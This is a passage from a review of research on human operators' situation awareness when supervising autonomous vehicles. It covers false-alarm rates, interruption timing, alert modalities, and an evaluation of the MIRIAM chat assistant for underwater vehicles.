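| Separate models for each sensor, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
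| EEG and eye tracking only, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

When the researchers shuffled the scores so they no longer matched the signals, the models did worse than guessing the average, so the signals contain some information. But the typical error for total awareness was still about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and Smith and colleagues say the predictions may not yet be useful for stepping in during a real task.

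The results may also overstate how well the method would work on a new operator. Every participant contributed data to both training and testing, so the models could partly learn who tended to score well. To reduce noise, the researchers also averaged each score with those of the trials before and after it, so training and test scores could overlap. EEG was among the most useful signals, but the wet electrodes took a long time to fit and were sensitive to movement.

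Even an accurate prediction would have limited use, because it could show that an operator's awareness was low but not which fact they had missed. Smith and colleagues suggest that a future interface could add alerts when perception is poor, combine information when comprehension is poor and show forecasts when projection is poor. This would require good predictions for each level, and so far those are weaker than the prediction for the total.

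### Is there one thing to measure?

The weak correlations and conflicting scores may mean that researchers are measuring awareness badly, or that awareness isn't a single thing. Nadine Sarter and David Woods took the second view in the 1990s, when they described awareness as "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities".

In a harsher criticism, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that terms such as complacency and situation awareness are folk models, everyday labels that seem to explain behaviour but only rename it. Suppose an investigator says that a crew flew into a hill because they lost situation awareness, and the only evidence for the loss is that they flew into the hill. Nothing could prove this explanation wrong. It also doesn't help prevent the next crash, because it leaves open whether the crew misread a dial, forgot a height or never received a warning.

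Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that awareness, workload and trust are distinct from performance, and that a large body of experiments supports these concepts. Awareness can be checked against the true state of the world. They also argued that telling these states apart is useful because they call for different remedies. An overloaded operator may need fewer tasks, for instance, while one who has misunderstood the situation may need a better display.

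The reply works for awareness that researchers test directly. An operator can get the battery question wrong even when the mission goes well, so a wrong answer is not just another name for a bad outcome. Dekker and Hollnagel's charge still applies to accident reports and to experiments that infer awareness only from performance. It also applies to Endsley's averages, because leaving out unfavourable results makes a theory very hard to refute. The correlation of 0.26 shows that the link between awareness and performance can be tested and is weaker than many researchers assumed.

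Neville Stanton and his colleagues dispute the idea that awareness is in one person's head. In their theory of distributed situation awareness, it belongs to the whole system of people and machines. Different parts of the system hold different information and pass it on when another part needs it, so no one has to know everything. On the submarine survey, for example, the vehicle, the log and the operators each held some of the information. Researchers who take this view study how information moves through the system instead of questioning each person. They would count a chat window as part of the system's awareness, and looking something up in it as normal use.

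This describes remote supervision well, but it can make a system look better informed than it is. The submarine's software, for instance, held bad compass values that no operator could see. Such information helps only if it reaches someone who recognises what it means and can act on it. A freeze probe can at least test whether that person recognises what it means.

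## When does an alert help, and when is it ignored or disruptive?

A machine may have information that its operator needs but has no reason to ask for. An alert delivers that information by interrupting, which is useful to someone who is watching several vehicles or doing other work until a warning comes. But a mistaken alert wastes the operator's time, and after enough of them the operator may stop responding.

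### Why most alerts about rare failures are false

An alerting system is a kind of detector. It combines sensor readings into a measure of how abnormal things look, and it sounds when that measure passes a threshold. There are four possible results:

| | Alert sounds | Alert stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Something has failed | Hit | Miss |
| Everything is normal | False alarm | Correct rejection |

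Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for deciding when to alert, separates a detector's sensitivity from its threshold. Sensitivity is how well the detector distinguishes failures from normal running. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, note that designers typically set the threshold low because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm.

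Suppose that an uncrewed boat has a failure in 1 of every 1,000 minutes. Its detector catches 95% of failures and wrongly fires in 5% of normal minutes. For an eight-hour watch of 480 minutes, the numbers are:

failures = 480 × 0.001 = 0.48

true alerts = 0.48 × 0.95 ≈ 0.46

false alarms = 479.5 × 0.05 ≈ 24

share of alerts that are real = 0.46 ÷ (0.46 + 24) ≈ 2%

The detector is right in 95% of minutes, but about 98% of its alerts are false because there are 999 normal minutes for every failure. The operator hears an alert about every 20 minutes, but a real one only about once every two watches. Silence is much more informative, since only about one silent minute in 19,000 contains a failure the detector missed.

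If the detector fired in only 0.1% of normal minutes and still caught 95% of failures, there would be about one false alarm every two watches, and 49% of alerts would be real. Raising the threshold isn't enough to achieve this, because the detector would also miss more failures. If its measure follows one bell curve in normal minutes and another of the same width during failures, a threshold high enough to cut false alarms to 0.1% of normal minutes would catch only 58% of failures, and about 37% of alerts would be real. Cutting false alarms this far while still catching 95% of failures takes better sensors or better software.

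Another option is for the detector to fire only after two abnormal minutes in a row. If its errors in successive minutes are independent and failures last long enough, it would give about 1.2 false alerts per watch and catch 90% of failures, and 27% of its alerts would be correct. The extra minute's delay is acceptable in a slow submarine but not in a car. Errors are often not independent, however. The Autosub submarine's false seabed readings, for example, kept recurring in deep water, so a second reading might well have confirmed the first.

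Earlier alerts give operators more time but are less certain. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes two tools that alert American air traffic controllers to conflicts between aircraft. One used the aircraft's current speed and heading to predict conflicts two or three minutes ahead. The other also used flight plans and predicted conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, but controllers generally thought it gave too many false or unnecessary alerts.

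### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alert, compliance and reliance. Compliance means responding when the alert sounds, quickly leaving other work to deal with it. Reliance means relaxing while the alert is silent, giving full attention to other work without checking the gauges. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, while missed problems should reduce reliance.

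In two experiments reported in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006), 32 and 24 people, including some licensed pilots, flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems. When their aids were unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks.

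An earlier experiment, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), used eye tracking to see where 39 student pilots directed their attention. The pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, looked for small camouflaged objects on the way and watched gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alerts and another had perfect ones. A third group's system gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while a fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers counted both systems as 60% reliable and told the pilots which kind of error to expect.

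| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time from alert to first look when busy | 19 s (from the failure) | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of looking time spent on gauges when not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

Pilots whose system tended to miss failures looked at the gauges as soon as an alert sounded, but in quiet periods they watched the gauges more than pilots with no alerts. They also seemed to find fewer of the camouflaged objects, although the difference was not clearly significant. Pilots who got more false alarms took 16 seconds to look, and then spent about seven seconds longer than the perfect-alert group checking the gauges before they responded. They were this slow even though about three-quarters of their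 alerts were real, compared with 2% in the boat example.

Pilots who got more false alarms watched the gauges about twice as much as those with perfect alerts, even though their system missed only one failure. They may have come to distrust the system in general. Even the less reliable alerts helped when pilots had time to check them. When the pilots were not busy, every group caught every failure, and all three groups with alerts responded faster than the group without.

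People can also check before deciding whether to believe an alert. A meta-analysis in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) found that people were more likely to act on alerts without checking when a larger share of alerts were true, and more likely to accept silence without checking when silence was more trustworthy. In Schuler's own experiments, people looked for threats in images while doing a tracking task. Participants learned from the result of each trial and adjusted their responses to alerts and to silence separately. Some of what looked like carelessness was a choice to accept less accurate detection in order to give more attention to the tracking task.

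With the boat's detector, an operator would have to check about 53 alerts to find one real failure, which would take nearly two hours at two minutes a check. This may be worthwhile if the failure could sink the boat, but not if it would only blur some photographs.

Accepting more false alarms can be worthwhile if it reduces misses. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching a display of nearby aircraft for possible collisions. Each 14-minute session included 80 aircraft. For one group of 12 pilots, the basic alerting system missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms per session. For another 12, it missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms. The second group distinguished conflicts from harmless traffic much better, and their tracking error was about 11% lower, though in some conditions they responded about a second later.

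Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement in detection, and it came from comparing two small groups. Still, the result supports a fairly low alert threshold. They warned against applying the result to systems that very rarely fail, because about 70% of the second group's alerts were true.

### How unreliable is too unreliable?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon reviewed experiments on imperfect aids and concluded that an aid can be worse than none if it is right less than about 70% of the time. Consistent with this, the busy drone pilots who had a 60% reliable system caught far fewer failures than those who had none. People may keep using such an aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

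The 70% figure is approximate. Rein and colleagues analysed 12 studies with a more formal method and put the crossover at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. They found no reliable relationship between an aid's benefit and its hit rate, its false alarm rate or the share of its alerts that were true.

The rule is also hard to apply to rare failures, because "right" includes every moment when the aid correctly stays silent. The boat's detector is right 95% of the time and passes easily, though nearly all its alerts are false. A disconnected detector that never sounded would be right 99.9% of the time. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the 20-minute conflict tool. Its reliability was above the whole confidence interval when they counted a large number of correct silences, and below the interval when they counted none.

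Wickens and Dixon also included only studies in which people could see all the raw data that the aid used. A person who can see the raw data may do better without a poor aid, but an operator waiting for a submarine to surface can't see it. For that operator, an onboard detector that is right 60% of the time might still be the best source of information available, and the experiments behind the 70% rule do not cover this case.

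### Do people at work stop listening?

False alarms may teach people to ignore true ones, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Air traffic control is a good place to test this outside the laboratory because recordings show both the alert and what the aircraft did next. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five American facilities and found that 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and aircraft there came too close together no more often than elsewhere.

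Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which may explain why the false alarms did little harm. They were already watching the traffic and used the alert as a backup. This is reassuring for people who have a continuous view of the situation, but it is weaker evidence about an operator who looks only when an alert arrives. About half of the alerts were real, so the study doesn't show what happens when only 2% are real.

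In some working systems, almost all alerts of one kind are false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false. The system had more than ten other kinds of alarm, several of which gave controllers accurate warnings. *The impacts of systematic false alarms* warns that if a false conflict alert sounds the same as other alarms, controllers may start to disregard those too. The risk is plausible, but a count of false alerts doesn't show that controllers' awareness fell.

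Hospitals have a more serious problem with alarm fatigue, in which staff become less responsive to alarms because so many need no action. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) cites research finding that only 10–20% of clinical alarms need any intervention. In intensive care, alarms may sound hundreds of times a day, and some staff deliberately silence them. A US accreditation body recorded 98 serious alarm-related events from 2009 to 2012, of which 80 ended in death. These figures do not show how many events were caused by alarm fatigue, since monitoring also fails because of flat batteries, loose leads and staff shortages.

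A technician watching many patients from a central station resembles a remote operator in some ways more than an air traffic controller does. If nobody at the station responds, a critical alarm may go no further. Shah and Senapati recommend sending life-threatening alarms straight to the responsible staff, and passing them to someone else after a set time. They report that when hospitals replaced one-way pagers with two-way voice or text devices, the share of messages that received a reply rose from as low as 19% to as high as 100% in controlled evaluations. A reply to an alert from an unattended vehicle would show that somebody had received it, though not that they had understood it.

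### Graded alerts

A graded or likelihood alert indicates how probable or serious a problem is, so the operator can respond accordingly. Suppose the boat's detector gives a red alert above the higher threshold from the earlier example and an amber alert between the two thresholds. An average watch would have about 24 amber alerts, less than 1% of them real, and 0.76 red alerts, 37% of them real. The detector is no more sensitive than before, but the operator now has good reason to treat a red alert as urgent.

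The evidence that graded alerts help is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1988 experiment in which graded alerts helped people respond to the alerts when their other task was hard, and a 2002 experiment in which graded alerts made visual search more accurate. In Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments, the ordinary system showed a red border or spoke "conflict conflict". The graded system added a middle level for borderline cases, with an amber border or a spoken "traffic traffic".

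Graded alerts were expected to let pilots leave the tracking task only for serious alerts, but two experiments found no general benefit. In the first, graded alerts did not improve detection, and they increased tracking error by about 7%, mostly when the alerts were visual. In the second, pilots detected conflicts less well with graded alerts when tracking was difficult. The less serious amber alert interrupted pilots just as the red one did, and they then had to decide what it meant. Grading may work better if lower-level alerts go into a log that the operator reads when convenient, but these experiments did not test that.

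People also make poor use of information about certainty. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a 2020 experiment, an aid gave people a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of how certain it was. With a neutral threshold, an aid this sensitive would be right about 93% of the time. People working with it still performed almost as badly as the least efficient models of teamwork predicted, and they combined information far less efficiently than pairs of people did. Schuler found that people who knew in advance how likely the alerts were to be right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people who had to learn this from experience.

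### What an interruption costs

Even a correct alert interrupts the operator's other work. Researchers often measure this disruption by the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the next step in the original task. In a 2004 experiment that Altmann and Trafton reported in *Task Interruption*, this lag was 3.8 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds between steps without an interruption. At that rate, the boat's 24 false alarms would add about 45 seconds of resumption time over a whole watch, besides the time spent dealing with the alarms.

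In three experiments with interruptions of up to a minute, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis found that people took longer to resume a task after longer or more demanding interruptions (*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, 2008). They suggest that a person's memory of what they were about to do fades unless they can rehearse it, and that a demanding interruption leaves less opportunity to rehearse. Checking whether a submarine's compass is faulty would probably disrupt other work much more than acknowledging a low battery.

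A short warning before an interruption can help people resume their task. Hodgetts and Jones, in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (2006), interrupted people who were solving simple puzzles. People resumed faster if they had a moment beforehand in which they could connect their next step with something on the screen. Changing those visual cues during the interruption made it harder to resume. An interface should therefore return the operator to the view of the vehicle they had left, with any changes marked.

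Sometimes people never resume an interrupted task, and measures of how many seconds they take to resume miss this. McFarlane (2002) recounts an airline accident at Detroit in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*. A controller interrupted the crew's preflight checklist with new taxiing instructions and a wind warning. The crew never returned to the checklist, took off without setting the flaps and crashed. The message was legitimate and the crew were professionals, but it came at a bad moment and nothing reminded them of the missed step.

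### Four ways to time a message

McFarlane compared four ways to choose that moment, using the example of a person who navigates a drone while eight software agents look for events that could affect its mission:

- **Immediate:** an agent interrupts at once, and the person has to stop navigating and deal with it.
- **Negotiated:** the agent announces that it has something, and the person decides when or whether to look.
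- **Mediated:** another program receives the request and chooses when to pass it on.
- **Scheduled:** messages arrive only at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

He tested these methods with 36 people playing a simple computer game. They moved stretcher-bearers back and forth to catch diplomats jumping from a building, and each diplomat had to bounce three times to survive. During each four-and-a-half-minute trial, 80 matching puzzles interrupted the game. Each puzzle covered the whole game, which kept running behind it.

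The immediate version showed each puzzle as soon as it was due. The negotiated version used a brief flash to signal a puzzle, and the player chose when to open it. The mediated version generally held puzzles back until few diplomats were in the air, and the scheduled version delivered them every 25 seconds.

| What the designer wants | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Most diplomats saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
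| Fewest wrong answers to puzzles | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Fewest puzzles left undone | Immediate or mediated | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Shortest wait for a puzzle to be done | Immediate | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Players' preference | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |

McFarlane recommends negotiation, or immediate interruption when small delays matter. This suits the distinction between updates and alerts, because an operator can safely postpone a progress report but not a warning that the boat is about to hit something. Negotiation also suits mixed initiative, where either side can start an exchange. For example, the system could briefly mention a battery problem and give the details when the operator asks.

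Players differed, however. Seventeen ranked negotiation first, but a quarter of the group ranked it third or last. The mediator used a crude rule based on how many diplomats were in the air. A better rule would have to estimate both how busy the operator is and how urgent the message is. It would then be another detector that can be wrong and that the operator has to supervise.

The game was also much faster than most supervision, with puzzles every few seconds. The puzzles had nothing to do with the diplomats and were all equally important. The poor result for scheduled messages is therefore only weak evidence against having a submarine report every 12 hours. It does show one difficulty that also applies to the submarine, which is that the situation keeps changing while the person cannot see it.

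McFarlane noticed that some players seemed to keep imagining how the game was progressing while it was hidden. When it reappeared, they moved the stretcher-bearers to the right place almost immediately. Others stopped thinking about the game once it was hidden and had to work out the situation again when it returned. He did not test this difference statistically, but it resembles projection. Players who could not project also tended to let puzzles pile up and then clear them all while new diplomats jumped unseen. An operator who saves all the messages for a quiet moment could similarly miss new trouble while working through them.

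### Tone, speech, text or vibration

Two theories make different predictions about audible alerts. One holds that people have partly separate capacities for sight and hearing, so a spoken alert should interfere less with a visual task than a visual alert would. The other holds that sound captures attention, so people should respond faster to an audible alert but do worse on the task it interrupts.

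Two experiments by Wickens and Colcombe compared spoken alerts with a coloured border. When the alerting system had a higher threshold and gave fewer alerts, pilots detected conflicts much better with speech, and their tracking did not suffer. With a lower threshold and more alerts, speech improved detection only slightly. Pilots responded to it about half a second faster, but their tracking error was 5% higher, and neither of these two differences was clearly significant. The results suggest that sound is most useful when alerts are infrequent.

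A tone is short and can reach someone who is looking away, but it rarely conveys more than that something has happened. If several faults share a tone, a false alarm about one can make supervisors distrust alarms about the others. A spoken alert can identify the vehicle and the fault, but it takes longer and leaves no record unless the system also writes it down. Both can go unheard in a noisy room, as Shah and Senapati report of alarms in intensive care.

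Text stays on the screen, so an operator can reread it or show it to the next person on shift. But it competes with everything else on the screen and does little for someone looking elsewhere. It may also be more disruptive than other ways of interrupting. McFarlane cites a 1992 study in which on-screen messages disrupted people entering data more than phone calls or visitors did. For a serious alert, it makes sense to use a sound to get attention and text to give the details.

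Vibration doesn't compete directly with a crowded screen or a noisy room. Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which adding touch improved performance, most of all under high workload. They also cite research on using touch to ask drivers to take over. But people can distinguish only fairly simple patterns. In pilot tests for their own experiment at Cranfield University, sweeping vibrations worked for a single hazard but confused people when several came at once, so the researchers used single points of vibration instead.

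In the experiment, 18 students and research staff, recruited in the summer of 2025, supervised a simulated self-driving vehicle or a drone. The ground vehicle had eight others around it, and the drone had 14 others at three heights. After about ten seconds, a sound marked the start of the danger, and up to three of the surrounding vehicles closed in. Participants tracked them using camera views alone, a vibrating vest alone with the screens off, or both. A vibration on the back showed the direction of a surrounding vehicle. For the drone, a vibration on the front also showed whether the other vehicle was above or below.

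After each trial, participants rated their awareness with SART, on ten-point scales, and their workload. The average awareness scores were:

| | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Awareness scores were significantly higher with the vest, with or without the screens, than with the screens alone. Ratings of understanding were significantly higher with both than with the screens alone, but the vest by itself did not reliably improve them. Workload did not differ reliably between the three arrangements. Supervising the drone led to lower awareness scores and higher workload than supervising the ground vehicle.

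In the drone trials, participants' SART scores were 5.5 points higher with the vest alone than with the screens, but this shows only that they felt more aware. About three-fifths of the difference came from lower ratings of demand, which SART subtracts from the score. A few vibrations are less demanding to follow than four camera views. Participants also had to report how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order, which could have tested their awareness objectively, but the published results do not include the accuracy of these reports.

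The vest was also tested under easier conditions than any real alerting system faces. The simulator supplied the exact position of every vehicle, and a hazard followed within seconds in every trial. Participants never had to stay alert through hours in which nothing happened, or decide whether to believe a vibration after a series of false alarms.

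## How does a chat interface for an autonomous mission work, and did it keep operators informed?

When MIRIAM, the chat assistant quoted earlier, sends an alert, the operator can reply with a question about it. Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh and SeeByte, a company that makes control software for underwater vehicles, developed MIRIAM for use with these vehicles.

In *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020) wrote that intelligent assistants "can help to maintain situation awareness of robot activities" by communicating updates and alerts. The only study they cited for this claim was Robb and colleagues' 2018 evaluation of MIRIAM, which had 16 participants.

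### From the vehicle to a sentence

MIRIAM runs beside SeeTrack, SeeByte's existing control screen, which shows a map and a table of each vehicle's status. Both get their information from Neptune, the company's autonomy software. Before a mission, the operator gives Neptune objectives, such as an area to survey or a suspected mine to revisit. Neptune plans a provisional route for each vehicle, and the operator can accept it or move objectives from one vehicle to another. The vehicles may still depart from this plan during the mission.

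*MIRIAM* (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2017) describes a first version that takes data from the mission plan, the vehicle's status as reported through Neptune, and mission reports from an older program. The system sorts this data into a database and repeatedly checks Neptune for new data. When the operator asks a question, it answers from what is already in the database and does not contact the vehicle.

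Suppose the operator types "What is the battery level of vehicle0?" A parser, a program that turns a sentence into a formal request, uses rules to identify the requested information (a battery level) and the vehicle. It takes vehicle names from the mission plan, so nobody has to program them in beforehand. An interaction manager, also rule-based, then chooses the type of reply, which could be a request for clarification. Here it fetches the latest battery reading, and a template turns the reading into a sentence such as "The battery level is 62 percent".

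If the operator then types "What about vehicle1?", the parser keeps the earlier request about the battery and changes only the vehicle. It handles pronouns in a similar way, so an operator who has asked where a survey is can then ask what time "it" finished. These shortcuts save typing, but the parser could pick the wrong vehicle or quantity. The sample battery reply does not name a vehicle, so an operator with two vehicles could not tell from the reply whether the parser had switched. Naming the vehicle in each answer would be a simple safeguard.

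Alerts and updates don't need a parser because the interaction manager starts these exchanges itself when new data show a fault, a low battery or a change of objective. This makes the dialogue mixed initiative. MIRIAM ranks messages by importance and pins critical alerts, so an operator returning from another task can still see them after the rest of the conversation has scrolled away.

Operators can also set reminders. In one example, the operator responds to a low-battery alert by asking MIRIAM for a reminder to have maintenance check the battery. Reminders offer some protection against forgetting an interrupted task, as the crew at Detroit did, but the operator has to remember to set one before getting distracted.

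The designers used rules and templates because their funders, who included the British defence ministry's research laboratory, wanted standardised wording that fitted operating procedures. Using templates also prevents the system from inventing a battery level, as a language model might. But a template can still pass on a faulty reading, and the rules cannot handle questions worded in ways the programmers did not anticipate.

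### An earlier system that filtered its reports

Researchers at Stanford University had built a similar interface, WITAS, for a robot helicopter from a Swedish project. In *The WITAS multi-modal dialogue system I*, Lemon, Bracy and colleagues (2001) argued that talking to a robot differs from the travel-planning conversations that most earlier dialogue systems focused on, because either side may need to speak at any moment, the conversation has no fixed end, and the world changes during it.

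*Multi-tasking and Collaborative Activities in Dialogue Systems* (Lemon, Gruenstein and colleagues, 2002) gives an example in which an operator tells the helicopter to look for a red car and then, while the search continues, to fly to a tower. When the operator asks what the helicopter is doing, the system reports both activities. When the operator asks what it will do next, the system replies that nothing is planned. Once the helicopter finds a red car, the system shows pictures and asks whether it is the right one. The system's vision is not good enough to decide this, so the operator has to stay involved in the search, at least at that point.

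WITAS records each activity and whether it is active, complete, failed, suspended or cancelled. Any change produces a possible report. Before speaking, the system drops reports that are no longer recent or are unrelated to a current activity, and merges those that overlap. It always reports warnings, such as low fuel.

This filtering reduces interruptions, but somebody has to decide in advance what counts as relevant. For example, the Southampton submarine's early surfacing was an important clue to the compass fault, but a filter might have treated it as a routine status change.

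In *Targeted Help for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Hockey, Lemon and colleagues reported an experiment in which 20 people new to spoken dialogue systems used WITAS to direct a simulated helicopter. When the system could not understand a command, one group saw only "not recognized". The other group heard what the system had picked up, what was wrong with it and an example of a command that would work. On the first task, 45% of the people without this help gave up, compared with 11% of those who had it. Robb and colleagues later wrote, mistakenly, that nobody had evaluated WITAS with human subjects.

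The experiment measured whether people completed their tasks and how fast, but not their awareness. The experimenters sometimes could not tell whether people were aware of the car, the main thing they had been sent to find. Some users landed the helicopter and clicked "finished" without mentioning the car, which was visible on the map.

### Answers that are already out of date

Both systems began with simulated vehicles, whose data are always available. A real underwater vehicle is harder to reach because radio hardly travels through seawater, so it has to communicate by sound. Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues (2018), in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications for Improved Command*, tested MIRIAM in a Scottish sea loch on six days over about six weeks. A 2.1-metre vehicle surveyed the seabed, and a small uncrewed boat relayed its acoustic messages by WiFi to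 a control room on shore. An operator there could ask MIRIAM about the mission, though commands still went through SeeTrack.

The acoustic modems had a maximum range of 3.5 km and could send up to 13.9 kilobits per second, or about 1.7 kilobytes. Sound travels roughly 1.5 km per second in seawater, so even at full range a message arrives in a little over two seconds. Most of the delay comes from waiting for a message to get through at all, since acoustic contact is often intermittent. The age of an answer is:

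age = time since the last reading arrived + time that reading took to arrive

The survey vehicle's endurance figures assume a speed of 2.5 knots. At that speed, the vehicle could be 770 metres from the position in the database if the last reading arrived ten minutes ago. MIRIAM would still answer a question about the vehicle's position immediately, because looking up an old reading takes no longer than looking up a new one. In the published sample conversation, each message shows when MIRIAM sent it, but the replies do not give the age of the data, so an operator could easily assume that a quick answer is current. Replies would be safer if they included the time of the reading and whether the link was still working.

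Delay also affects alerts. If an operator has heard nothing for ten minutes, the vehicle may be fine or its warning may not have got through. The earlier calculation that silence is strong evidence of normal operation depends on every alert reaching the operator.

The trials revealed two problems that had not appeared in the simulator. The simulator treated vehicles as always connected to WiFi, so MIRIAM's code for finding them could not handle intermittent contact. The real vehicle also formatted some messages differently from the simulated one. MIRIAM still relayed the plan and objectives correctly, but the difference affected the vehicle's GPS position. A chat interface can therefore report the wrong position in the same confident wording it uses for a correct plan.

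By the end of the trials, the operator could monitor a live mission from shore and ask questions about it. The researchers did not test how much the operator knew about the mission.

### Sixteen engineers and a simulated mission

The evidence on awareness comes from the 2018 evaluation, which simulated a mission with one vehicle. Robb and colleagues recruited 14 men and two women from the company that made the control software, all of whom had worked on developing it. None had used the chat assistant before, and they learned about it from a short tutorial sheet.

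The participants first filled in a questionnaire about whether they preferred to think in detailed pictures of objects, in spatial diagrams or in words. They then followed the mission at eight times normal speed, with a video recording of SeeTrack on one side of the screen and a working chat window on the other. At set points, the experimenter paused the mission and asked a question aloud. The eight questions covered the three levels of awareness. A perception question might be about the vehicle's current objective, a comprehension question about the progress of the whole mission, and a projection question about whether the battery would last to the recovery point. After each answer, the participant said whether it had come from the chat, from SeeTrack or from both.

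| Measure | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 85.2% | 87.5% | 62.5–100% |
| Answers that used the chat, out of 8 | 6.3 | 6 | 4–8 |
| Answers that used SeeTrack, out of 8 | 3.9 | 4 | 2–6 |
| Chat queries that got an appropriate reply | 79% | 79% | 58–100% |
| Usability of the combined system, out of 100 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 47.5–97.5 |
| Satisfaction with the chat, from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5–4.1 |

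The mean of 85.2% equals 109 correct answers out of 128. An answer from both sources counted once for each. If participants named a source every time, the average person took about four of the eight answers from the chat alone, two from SeeTrack alone and two from both. The preference for chat was statistically significant, and it surprised the researchers because the participants had helped to build SeeTrack.

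People who used the chat more also answered more questions correctly. But a third factor was involved, since people who preferred to think in spatial diagrams used the chat less (a correlation of −0.56) and scored lower (−0.51). The researchers therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes the part of a relationship that a third variable can account for:

partial correlation = (a − b × c) ÷ √((1 − b²) × (1 − c²))

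Here *a* is the correlation between chat use and accuracy, *b* between spatial preference and chat use, and *c* between spatial preference and accuracy. After correcting for spatial preference, the correlation with accuracy was 0.72 for chat use and −0.58 for SeeTrack use, so people who relied more on SeeTrack's map and table tended to score lower. Solving the formula for *a*, with 0.72 as the result and −0.56 and −0.51 as the other two correlations, gives an uncorrected correlation of about 0.80.

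With only 16 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.72 runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. The two partial correlations also partly reflect the same finding, because each person had only eight answers to divide between the two sources, so someone who took more from the chat generally took fewer from SeeTrack.

Robb and colleagues concluded that adding chat supports awareness whatever a person's thinking style, and that it can improve awareness compared with graphics alone. The study found an association but could not measure the effect of adding chat, because nobody worked with graphics alone. Without the chat, the same 16 people might have scored 70%, or 90%. The claim about thinking style also goes too far. A partial correlation gives one figure for the whole group after allowing for spatial preference, and does not test whether chat is equally useful to people with strong and weak spatial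 preferences.

### Remembering or looking it up

Robb and colleagues described their method as similar to Endsley's freeze probe, but they reported only pausing the mission, not hiding the displays. Other details strongly suggest that the chat and the recorded map stayed in view and that participants could use the chat to answer. Participants rated how easy it was to get the information they needed for the questions. The researchers timed their answers and, in the conclusions, described the task as extracting information from the interface.

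If so, the score of 85.2% mainly shows how well people could look up answers to questions that someone else had chosen. This is useful, particularly for an operator who has just been called to a vehicle after hours of other work. But participants could search without missing anything because the mission was paused, whereas a real vehicle keeps moving while its operator rewords a question.

Participants sometimes had to reword their questions. MIRIAM replied appropriately to 78.8% of all queries, so about one in five failed. The figure rose to 84.0% when questions outside its subject were excluded, and to 86.4% when misspelled ones were excluded too. When it failed, MIRIAM sometimes replied that it did not know and sometimes gave a wrong answer, which is worse for awareness because the operator may not notice. One participant complained that it is hard to think of another way to put a question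 once you have one wording in mind.

These failures may help to explain the correlation between chat use and accuracy. The share of queries that succeeded ranged from 58% for one participant to 100% for another. Participants whose wording suited the parser would get a reply, name the chat as their source and answer correctly, while those whose queries failed would have to rely on the map and might get the answer wrong. Chat use and accuracy would then rise together even if everyone could have done just as well with SeeTrack in its normal form.

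The participants watched a recording of SeeTrack so that everyone would see the same mission, which meant they could not click on the map for more detail. One participant said the chat made it easy to get information that is otherwise hard to find unless you are an expert on SeeTrack. These participants were experts, but the recording took away much of the benefit of knowing where to look. It may also have disadvantaged people who prefer spatial displays the most, which would help to explain their lower scores.

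The way the researchers counted sources is a more serious problem for the claim about updates and alerts. They counted both MIRIAM's unprompted messages and its replies to participants' questions as "chat". If most of the correct answers came from those replies, the study provides little evidence about whether updates and alerts keep people aware. The researchers also did not publish separate scores for perception, comprehension and projection, so the 19 wrong answers might have been spread evenly across the three or might have been mostly failures to predict what the vehicle would do.

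### What happened to the "don't know" answers?

The researchers marked "don't know" as wrong but gave no rule for recording its source. A person who doesn't know the answer may have no source to name, so the method itself could produce part of the correlation.

Suppose two engineers both use the chat for six questions and SeeTrack for two. One answers all eight correctly, which gives a chat count of 6 and a score of 100%. The other says "don't know" to two of the chat questions and names no source for them, which gives a chat count of 4 and a score of 75%. Chat use would then seem to go with accuracy, even though both engineers used the chat equally often.

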